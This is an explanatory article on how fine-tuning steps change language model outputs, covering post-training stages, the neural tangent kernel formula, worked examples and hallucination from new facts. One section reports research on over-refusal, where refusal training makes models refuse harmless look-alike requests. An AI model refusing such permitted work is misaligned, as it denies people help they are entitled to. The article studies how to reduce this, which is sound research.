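# Learning dynamics of LLM fine-tuning: how training examples change a language model, from supervised to reinforcement learning

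## What is fine-tuning, and what does one training step change?

Fine-tuning takes a language model that can already continue text and trains it further, on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it answers. A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a stop token. Fine-tuning keeps this procedure but changes the weights, and therefore the probabilities, in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples.

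In pretraining, the first and far larger round of training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training follows, usually in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, and a reward determines how much each one counts in training.

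### The stages in one documented model

Most developers publish little about what goes into these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives recipes for several variants. The table follows the Think model with 7 billion weights, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

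| Stage | Data | Who produced the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens: web pages, academic PDFs, code | Mostly people |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | 100 billion, then 50 billion tokens: maths, code, instructions, reasoning traces, long documents | People and other models |
| SFT | 2.27 million prompts with answers | Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
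| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | Qwen 3 32B (preferred) and Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) |
| RL | About 105,000 prompts | The model itself |

The supervision in this SFT data comes mostly from other models, which wrote nearly all the answers, including the reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers for maths, code and instructions with checkable constraints, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Some of the prompts come from real users. A third of the examples come from one maths collection that repeats each problem 16 times with different solutions. For part of the code data, the developers ran the answers against test cases and discarded those that failed.

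The developers also trained the Think model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that widens the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected answer, relative to a reference model. They built these preference pairs without anyone judging the answers too. They took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer. They tried this because further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's reasoning made their model worse. The same kind of text improved the model on many benchmarks when it was paired with worse answers.

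For RL, the developers supplied prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass tests. Scoring answers with checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, however, and for those another language model grades the answers. Before training, the developers sampled eight answers per prompt and dropped every prompt that the model solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

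This order is a convention. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, followed it for a newer open model, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put RL before DPO for a family of Swiss public-sector models. Olmo 3 itself has a variant, RL-Zero, that applies RL directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares such routes checkpoint by checkpoint.

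### On-policy and off-policy answers

In RL, the model that generates answers is called the policy. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from people, other models or an older version of the same model. The SFT and preference data of Olmo 3 Think are off-policy, and its RL data are roughly on-policy.

The "more or less" is there for engineering reasons. Answers in this RL stage average over 10,000 tokens, and sampling them takes far longer than updating the weights, so the developers do both at the same time. The weights may therefore have changed before an answer is used for training. Liu and colleagues describe their RL stage as one step off-policy for this reason. In a later distillation stage, they alternated sampling and updating so that every answer came from the current weights. The sampling software and the training software can also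 assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Both teams correct for this by weighting tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap.

Preference tuning can also use the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model on online pairs, which are sampled from the model itself during training, and their 70-billion-weight model on a mix of online and offline pairs.

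The source of an answer should matter because the size of a training update depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer. Ren and Sutherland (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that answers written elsewhere probably have low probability under the model, while answers the model sampled tend to have higher probability, because sampling picks likely answers more often.

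### One supervised step by hand

The last layer of the model produces a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter; adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

SFT then measures how badly the model predicted the example, using the cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of its token losses. At each position, the input contains the example's own earlier tokens, not tokens the model sampled. Prompt tokens are usually left out of the loss. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrains a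 small OLMo 2 model with an SFT loss that covers only the assistant's tokens.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that training can adjust. Gradient descent moves each number slightly against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. For softmax followed by cross-entropy, the slope for logit $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

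Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third is the next token in the training example. We take one training step of size 1 directly on the logits.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.09 | −0.91 | +0.91 | 0.28 |
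| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit, which gives 0.329, 0.222, 0.224 and 0.010, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.785. The loss falls from 2.41 to 1.26.

Nearly all the probability that token 3 gains comes from token 1, previously the most likely token. Token 4's probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0126 although its logit falls, because the logits of the other wrong tokens fall further and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Token 2's probability falls with a step size of 1, but with a step size of 0.1 it rises slightly, to 0.302. So lowering a wrong token's logit does not always make that token less likely, and whether it does can depend on the step size.

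The push on the correct token is one minus its probability. Here the correct token is token 3 and the push is 0.91; it would have been 0.40 for token 1 and 0.99 for token 4. SFT therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Off-policy answers can contain many such tokens, whereas sampling from this model would have produced token 3 only 9% of the time.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the whole probability distribution is. When it is low, the model is confident and its sampled outputs vary little. In the example, entropy rises from 0.93 to 1.13 (in natural-log units) because the training step raised the probability of an unlikely token. If the correct token had been token 1, entropy would have fallen to 0.76.

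The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log (q_i/p_i)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from another, $p$. From the old probabilities to the new ones, it is 0.16. Swapping the two gives 0.13, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RL recipes often penalize this divergence to keep the model near a reference model. The OLMo 2 retraining in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses a penalty coefficient of 0.01. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3 to allow freer updates, and report that this did not destabilize training.

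### From logits to weights

A real training step changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. The learning rates are tiny and differ a good deal between stages. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrains the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, uses a rate of 0.00008 for SFT and 0.000001 for both DPO and RL. Liu and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0001 for SFT and 0.00000008 for DPO, more than a thousand times less. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate is a fair guide to how much a weight changes in one step. It doesn't indicate how many steps are taken or how much any particular answer changes.

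Some runs leave the original weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices have about 131,000 in total at rank 16.

Either way, the same weights serve every prompt. A step that makes one answer to one question more likely also shifts the probabilities of other answers to that question, and of answers to questions that were nowhere in the batch. Learning dynamics is the study of those shifts, step by step. Ren and Sutherland define it through a single question: after one gradient update on an example $x_u$, how does the model's prediction on $x_o$ change? With $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities, the update is

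$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)$$

and the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) = \log \pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x_o) - \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x_o).$$

When the two examples are the same, this is the hand calculation above, except that the step now changes the model's output by changing its weights.

The more familiar way to study fine-tuning, comparing the model before and after, can miss changes in between. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO, and 88.2 at the end. The 32-billion version also dipped after DPO. Researchers can find such dips by testing checkpoints from every stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family. But each checkpoint's score reflects the combined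 effect of many updates, so we can't tell from it which of the 200,000 preference pairs lowered the score, or whether a few caused most of the drop while the rest helped.

Following single updates shows that directly, but only approximately. Ren and Sutherland keep only the part of the change that is proportional to the learning rate, and to add up the effects of many steps they assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Both simplifications can introduce error. In the four-token example, the proportional part alone predicts that a step of size 1 makes token 2 about 7 per cent more likely, but the token actually becomes about 6 per cent less likely.

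## How does training on one example change answers to other questions?

Before taking a training step on one example, we can estimate how it will change the model's answer to another prompt. Ren and Sutherland derive this estimate as a product of three factors: the model's error on the training example, how much its answers to the two prompts depend on the same weights, and the probabilities it currently assigns to possible answers to the other prompt.

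### The one-step formula

The derivation is easiest for a model that makes a single prediction, such as which digit an image shows. Let $x_u$ be the training input, $y_u$ its correct label and $x_o$ the input whose prediction we observe. The model computes a vector $z$ of $V$ logits, one per class. The matrix $J(x)$ contains the slope of each logit with respect to each weight at input $x$, with one row per logit and one column per weight.

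By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $J(x_u)^\top G$, where $G$ holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights by $-\eta J(x_u)^\top G$, and this changes the logits at $x_o$ by roughly $J(x_o)$ times that amount. It remains to turn changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Under softmax, the log-probability of a class changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change across all logits, weighted by their current probabilities. The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ performs that subtraction, which gives

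$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^\top.$$

The leftover term grows with the square of the learning rate and the squared size of the logit gradients at the training input.

For cross-entropy, $G$ is the predicted distribution minus the target, the same $p_i - y_i$ as in the hand calculation. It shrinks as the model learns the example, so training on an answer the model already predicts with near certainty has little effect on its other predictions. The loss enters the formula only through $G$, so a different training method changes $G$ but not the other two factors.

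$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), a $V \times V$ matrix. Each entry measures how much pushing one logit at $x_u$ moves one logit at $x_o$ through the weights they share. Ren and Sutherland summarize the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and use it to measure how similar two inputs are for the model. The norm has no sign, so it reflects the size of an effect but not its direction. In their language-model runs, training on ordinary English had a large effect on scrambled word sequences, making them less likely.

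The paper illustrates this with LeNet, a small image classifier, learning the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" on other images of 4s. It also does so on images of 9s, where "4" is wrong, because many 9s look like 4s and the kernel between them is large. Predictions on images that look very different barely change. Training on 9s likewise raises the probability of "9" on images of 4s, and after many steps the classifier gives "9" noticeably more probability on those images than most other wrong digits. The same happens with 3 and 5, and with 5 and 8.

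To illustrate the factors, suppose there are three classes and $K = kI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $k$ times the learning rate is 0.1.

| Class | Probability on the training image (a 4) | $G$ | Probability on an image of a 9 | Change in log-probability there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | +0.054 |
| 9 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.70 | −0.016 |
| Other | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 | +0.004 |

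On the image of a 9, the step raises the probability of "4" from 0.20 to about 0.21 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.70 to about 0.69. If the kernel were ten times smaller, all three changes would be too. The last row shows the effect of $A$. The logit for "other" falls by 0.010, but the weighted average of the logits falls by 0.014, so "other" gains a little probability. Token 4 in the earlier hand calculation gained probability for the same reason.

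### Whole answers

The formula extends to whole answers because the training program feeds in the prompt and the answer at once, and a causal mask prevents each position from using any later token. Every position is then a one-token prediction with a known input, and the formula applies to each pair of positions. Writing $\chi$ for a prompt joined to an answer, the change in the prediction at position $m$ of the observed answer is

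$$[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m(\chi_o)\, K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G_l(\chi_u) + O(\eta^2),$$

where $l$ runs over the $L$ tokens of the training answer.

The kernel now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so we can use it to study how learning one answer to a question changes the probability of another answer to the same question. The probability of a paraphrase of the training answer will generally change differently from that of an unrelated sentence of the same length. Ren and Sutherland tracked many such answers during SFT, including answers that belonged to other questions.

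The formula covers the probability of a given text. It doesn't predict what the model will write when it samples, because a small change at the first token can change the rest of the answer. For a similar reason, Ren and Sutherland do not claim that the formula covers reinforcement learning in general, though they say it still works where the implementation scores a fixed text by its probability.

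Computing the kernel exactly is impractical for a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 10 billion entries for every pair of positions, and each entry is an inner product over all the weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* by summing all the logits before taking the gradient, which leaves one number per pair of inputs. Across four models and four tasks, the rank correlation between this shortcut and the standard kernel was between 0.957 and 0.999.

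### One number for a pair of examples

Often it is enough to know whether the loss on a query $q$ rises or falls after a step on example $p$. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss on $q$ changes by about $\nabla \mathcal{L}_q \cdot \delta$, and a gradient step on $p$ makes $\delta = -\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_p$. So

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_q \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_p.$$

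For example, a model with two weights might have a loss gradient of (3, 1) on the training example $p$ and (2, −1) on the query $q$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on $p$ changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.01. The first change lowers the query's loss by 0.06 and the second raises it by 0.01, for a predicted fall of 0.05. The loss on $p$ should fall by 0.10. The same step would raise the loss by 0.01 on a query with gradient (−1, 2) and leave it unchanged on one with gradient (1, −3).

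The product of the two gradients is a compressed form of the earlier formula. Expanding both gradients with the chain rule turns their product into $G_q^\top K G_p$, which depends on both the similarity of the two inputs and the model's errors on each. A product near zero may therefore mean that the examples are unrelated or that the model already answers one of them well.

From the same starting weights, a step on $q$ would also lower the loss on $p$ by 0.05. The changes in probability may differ, because $A$ and $G$ differ between the two inputs. Ren and Sutherland find such unequal effects within pairs of digits.

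The approximation fails for large steps. Suppose the query's loss has a second derivative of 20 along the first weight. At a learning rate of 0.01, that weight changes by 0.03, so the curvature adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 \times 0.03^2 = 0.009$ and the loss falls by 0.041 instead of the predicted 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.5, but the curvature adds 0.9 and the loss rises by 0.4.

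The effect also depends on the optimizer. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close relative, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) approximates early training with Adam by a rule that moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. Under this rule, the predicted change in the loss on $q$ depends on $\nabla \mathcal{L}_q \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}_p)$. In the example, the signs for $p$ are (1, 1) and their product with (2, −1) is 1, so the predicted fall in the loss on $q$ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. The effect is also no longer symmetric, because a step on $q$ would lower the loss on $p$ by 0.02.

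Adam can reverse the prediction. For a query with gradient (1, −2), the plain product is +1, so the loss should fall, but the signed product is −1, so the loss should rise. Later in training, Adam's steps depend on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when the batch is large. A score built from plain gradients is therefore a rough guide to what an Adam step does.

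### Does the kernel stay the same during fine-tuning?

The formula holds for one step from one set of weights. To add up thousands of steps, we need to know how the kernel $K$ changes along the way. In theory, it stays constant for infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights. Fine-tuning, however, starts from pretrained weights in a network of finite width. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) offers a proof that the kernel also stays stable from a pretrained start if the transformer is wide enough, but we have to measure whether a particular model is wide enough.

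Ren and Sutherland's analysis requires only that the relative influence between examples stay stable, so $K$ itself can change. They checked this directly on the digits by computing the full kernel for 200 images after every epoch (one pass through the training data) for 1,000 epochs. After about 30 messy epochs, the overall size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which was fairly stable. The kernel changed least late in training, the stage they consider closest to fine-tuning.

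For language models, the full kernel was too expensive, so they used a lower bound. The change in log-probabilities can't exceed the product of the norms of the three factors and the learning rate. Dividing the observed change by the norms of $A$ and $G$ therefore gives a minimum size for $K$. This minimum was fairly steady for different types of answer during both SFT and DPO. I would not put much weight on that, if only because – 

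the kernel could change a good deal above a steady minimum, and the minimum itself comes from the very probability changes that the kernel is supposed to explain. The models were also small and date from before 2025.

Malladi and colleagues had earlier tested separately whether the output after fine-tuning matches a linear prediction from the starting weights and whether the kernel is about the same afterwards. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. The thresholds were lenient, since the linear prediction had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel's average relative change only had to be below 2.

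The linear prediction can be inaccurate over a whole run even when the kernel looks stable. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all five runs with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent passed the kernel test but failed the linear one.

Malladi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning stays close to linear when the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, because the model then needs only a small adjustment. For the question-classification task TREC, their prompt was just a colon, and a classifier built from the starting kernel reached 56 per cent accuracy with 16 examples per class, against 80 per cent for fine-tuning. On a news-topic task, the kernel classifier did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but training with Adam departed from the linear prediction. They attribute this departure to the larger learning rate that gave the best score.

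Kernels look much more stable in more recent models. Wang and colleagues compared kernels before and during fine-tuning in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two kernels have the same pattern, even if their sizes differ. Over ten epochs, the similarity was mostly above 0.99 with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The lowest value after ten epochs was 0.979, for Qwen3-8B on medical questions, where the three runs also differed most. Longer training had little effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose similarity stayed above 0.997 for 50 epochs on financial sentiment, even with the learning rate raised tenfold to 0.002. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.02.

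Wang and colleagues' measurements support a stable overall pattern on narrow tasks at ordinary learning rates, but they don't show that the ranking of individual examples by influence survives. Suppose that all the entries of a kernel lie near 1 and differ from one another by about 10 per cent. If training reshuffled those differences completely, the cosine would still be about 0.99, although the differences decide which examples have more influence than others. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound under which, at a cosine of 0.99, the error in each step can reach 14 per cent of the largest change that a kernel of that size could produce.

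Other papers assume linearity or enforce it. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) extends the assumption to all of post-training and calls it a reasonable hypothesis. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training does not always behave linearly and adds a penalty that keeps it close to linear.

### Refusals that spill over to harmless questions

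A model trained to refuse harmful requests often refuses harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced this over-refusal to the kernel. The researchers fine-tuned three models from 2024 on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes rose together. Partway through training, the smallest model gave stock refusals a combined probability of about 10 per cent even on ordinary prompts.

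To keep the kernel manageable, they computed it only for the first token of the answer, the most likely candidates for that token, and a subset of the weights. They chose the first token because earlier work found that it largely determines whether a model refuses. For each candidate, they took the gradient of its logit on one prompt, moved the weights slightly forwards and backwards along that gradient, and recorded how the logits on the other prompt changed. They then divided the norm of the resulting kernel by the norm of the second prompt's kernel with itself.

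They did this for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed high throughout SFT. A training step that teaches refusal on a harmful prompt should therefore also make refusals more likely on its look-alikes, much as a step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s. The norm alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish increases from decreases and it covers more than the tokens that begin a refusal.

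Lu and colleagues also tried to lower the similarity, which is a better test. Before the usual SFT, they added a short contrastive stage on 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts. This stage made the model's internal activations more similar for prompts of the same type and less similar for prompts of different types, while keeping the later layers frozen. The kernel similarity between the two types fell substantially, and the models then refused fewer harmless prompts. The table gives results on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 look-alikes not used in the contrastive stage. "Look-alikes added" means that the SFT data also included look-alikes with proper answers.

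| Model | Training | Look-alikes answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard SFT | 72% | 72% |
| | Look-alikes added | 69% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard SFT | 34% | 95% |
| | Look-alikes added | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard SFT | 59% | 93% |
| | Look-alikes added | 59% | 91% |
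| | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 91% |

Adding look-alikes to the SFT data helped only the 7-billion-parameter model on this test. That fits the kernel account, in which examples that teach refusal on one type of prompt and answering on another partly undo each other if the two types are closely coupled. The gains on XSTest, another set of look-alikes, are larger for some models, but the contrastive stage trained on those same 250 prompts. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45 to 39 per cent, and a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its answers to the standard model's only 46 per cent of the time.

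Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the activations must shrink the kernel, but one step reverses an inequality. It uses an inner product as an upper bound on the product of two norms, when by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is a lower bound. The support for their explanation therefore comes from the measurements, and the contrastive stage may have changed more than the kernel.

The contrastive stage took less than a minute of GPU time, and the SFT that followed took around 20 minutes. Standard SFT had left the similarity between prompts almost unchanged. The kernel's stability therefore depends on the kind of training, and a loss that acts directly on the model's internal features can change the kernel quickly.

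## What does supervised fine-tuning change first, and what does it change later?

Early in supervised fine-tuning, a model assigns more probability to many kinds of ordinary text, including answers that are not in its training data. Later, most of that text loses probability while the training answers keep gaining it. Ren and Sutherland found this by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of texts during training.

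They trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers from one of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of these prompts, they also prepared other texts, such as ChatGPT paraphrases of the preferred answer. After every 25 updates (100 examples), they computed the log-probability of each text as an answer to its prompt and averaged the results. The curves had similar shapes in all five models they compared.

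| Text scored as an answer to the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer, used in training | Rises throughout |
| Paraphrases of it, or the rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An answer to a test question, or a random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer with its words scrambled | Falls throughout |
| The preferred answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

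Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two effects of each update. The update raises the probability of texts that resemble the training answer, by an amount that depends on the kernel. It also lowers the probability of every answer except the training answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. Paraphrases of the training answer become more likely at first because the first effect is stronger. As the model learns the training answer, its error shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it, so the paraphrases become less likely.

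A smaller error can't by itself turn a rise into a fall, because the pull and the push in the one-step formula both come from the same error term $G$, so shrinking it slows both. The kind of error that remains must change too. The model probably first learns what the training answers have in common, such as their dialogue format, which paraphrases share. The remaining errors then lie in the words that distinguish the training answer from its paraphrases, and correcting those makes the paraphrases less likely. The timing fits this explanation, since the likelihood of random English sentences, which were mostly descriptions, began to fall earlier than that of answers to test questions, which have the same question-and-answer style as the training data.

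Scrambled text lacks even the general features of English prose, so its probability falls from the start. The probability of answers to other training questions keeps rising because the model is also trained on those answers with their own prompts.

The best evidence that training on an answer also pulls up the probability of similar answers comes from switching which answers the models train on. When the models trained on preferred answers, paraphrases of those answers lost probability more slowly than the model's own original answer, but paraphrases of rejected answers did not show this slower decline. Training on the rejected answers reversed the pattern. However, the texts a model treats as similar don't always have similar meanings. Training on one text written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, whatever their topic.

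### Do answers leak from one question to another?

Ren and Sutherland suggest that the last curve in the table explains one kind of hallucination (fluent but false output), in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. They measured the log-probability of complete, fixed answers, but didn't sample answers from the fine-tuned models and count how often this happened. The link to hallucination is therefore a hypothesis, and they present it as one.

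The curves also show that, on the probed prompts, the preferred answer gained log-probability faster than the borrowed ones, so the borrowed answers became less likely relative to it. The risk of the model giving a borrowed answer should be greater on new questions, where training supplies no competing answer. According to the literature review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024: when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response imitates the training answers to questions that were also unfamiliar.

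### New facts come late, and errors follow

Training on facts the model couldn't already produce leads to hallucination more directly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, with short questions such as where a town is located. They asked the model each question ten times, with a different set of four worked examples each time. Each time, they collected 16 sampled answers and one greedy answer, built by choosing the most likely token at each step. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct, and as highly known if the greedy answer was correct every time. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

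The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, even though SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. A likely reason is that an example with a known fact mostly teaches the question-and-answer format, which all the other examples reinforce, while nothing else in the data helps the model learn an arbitrary new fact.

Accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from training made almost no difference. By 50 epochs the model had fitted all the facts, and training on the unknown ones had clearly reduced accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6 per cent of highly known test questions at its peak, but 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs. For a model trained only on highly known facts, the figures were 98.7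 and 98.4 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear relation between test accuracy in per cent and two fractions of the training set, the known examples fitted so far and the unknown examples fitted so far:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\, f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\, f_{\text{unknown}}.$$

Suppose that half of the training set consists of facts the model doesn't know. When the model has fitted 90 per cent of the known half and 10 per cent of the unknown half, those examples make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, and the predicted accuracy is 39.8 per cent. When it has fitted everything, the predicted accuracy is 36.4 per cent. The coefficient for unknown facts was also negative, at −3.0, on question types absent from training.

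Stopping early or filtering out unknown facts avoids most of this damage. But training only on highly known facts gave lower overall accuracy (40.5 per cent) than training on facts for which the model's most likely answer was only sometimes correct (43.6 per cent).

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same sequence in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, models from 2024 with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on held-out known facts. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had previously answered the question correctly. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stopped falling once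 the model had learned them, and it didn't fall at all when the training data contained only known facts.

### Which old facts suffer?

This damage might occur because training on questions the model can't answer teaches it a general habit of guessing, or because the new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts with similar internal representations.

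To separate these explanations, the researchers trained the model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had plausible names, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the model learned a million facts with plausible names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers, at any scale. They also tested mixtures of the two with 10,000 new facts. The similarities in the table are cosines between the model's representations of invented places and real cities before fine-tuning.

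| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If limited storage were the problem, a million identifiers should also have displaced old facts. If the problem were a general habit of guessing, it should have developed with either kind of name. But the model could have learned to guess only about things that look like place names, which would produce a similar table.

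Kaplan and colleagues support interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$, each answer has a vector $u$, and the score of an answer depends on how strongly the memory links the two. Training on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta \, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}_j \rangle \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

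where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions for $j$. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects and plays the part of the kernel. The difference $u_a - \bar{u}_j$ reflects the error on the new fact. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, "Greece" also gains score for Milan, because the two subjects overlap. The model forgets Milan's country when "Greece" overtakes "Italy". This predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the size of the losses, which grow fivefold while the similarity grows by a factor of 1.6.

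The results with identifiers are also relevant to Ren and Sutherland's hypothesis. After training on up to a million examples with country names as answers, the model still located real cities almost as accurately as before. Frequent training on an answer is therefore not enough to make the model give it in place of correct answers to other questions, even questions of the same form. The questions' subjects must also overlap, at least for short factual answers.

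A penalty on changes to the model's outputs can reduce interference while still letting the model learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then added a KL-divergence penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. When training on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where facts are incidental, standard SFT lost 7.4 points from the peak and the penalized version lost 1.7. Standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below the original model, so most of its drop reversed a gain made earlier in training.

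### One strange text can leak within a few steps

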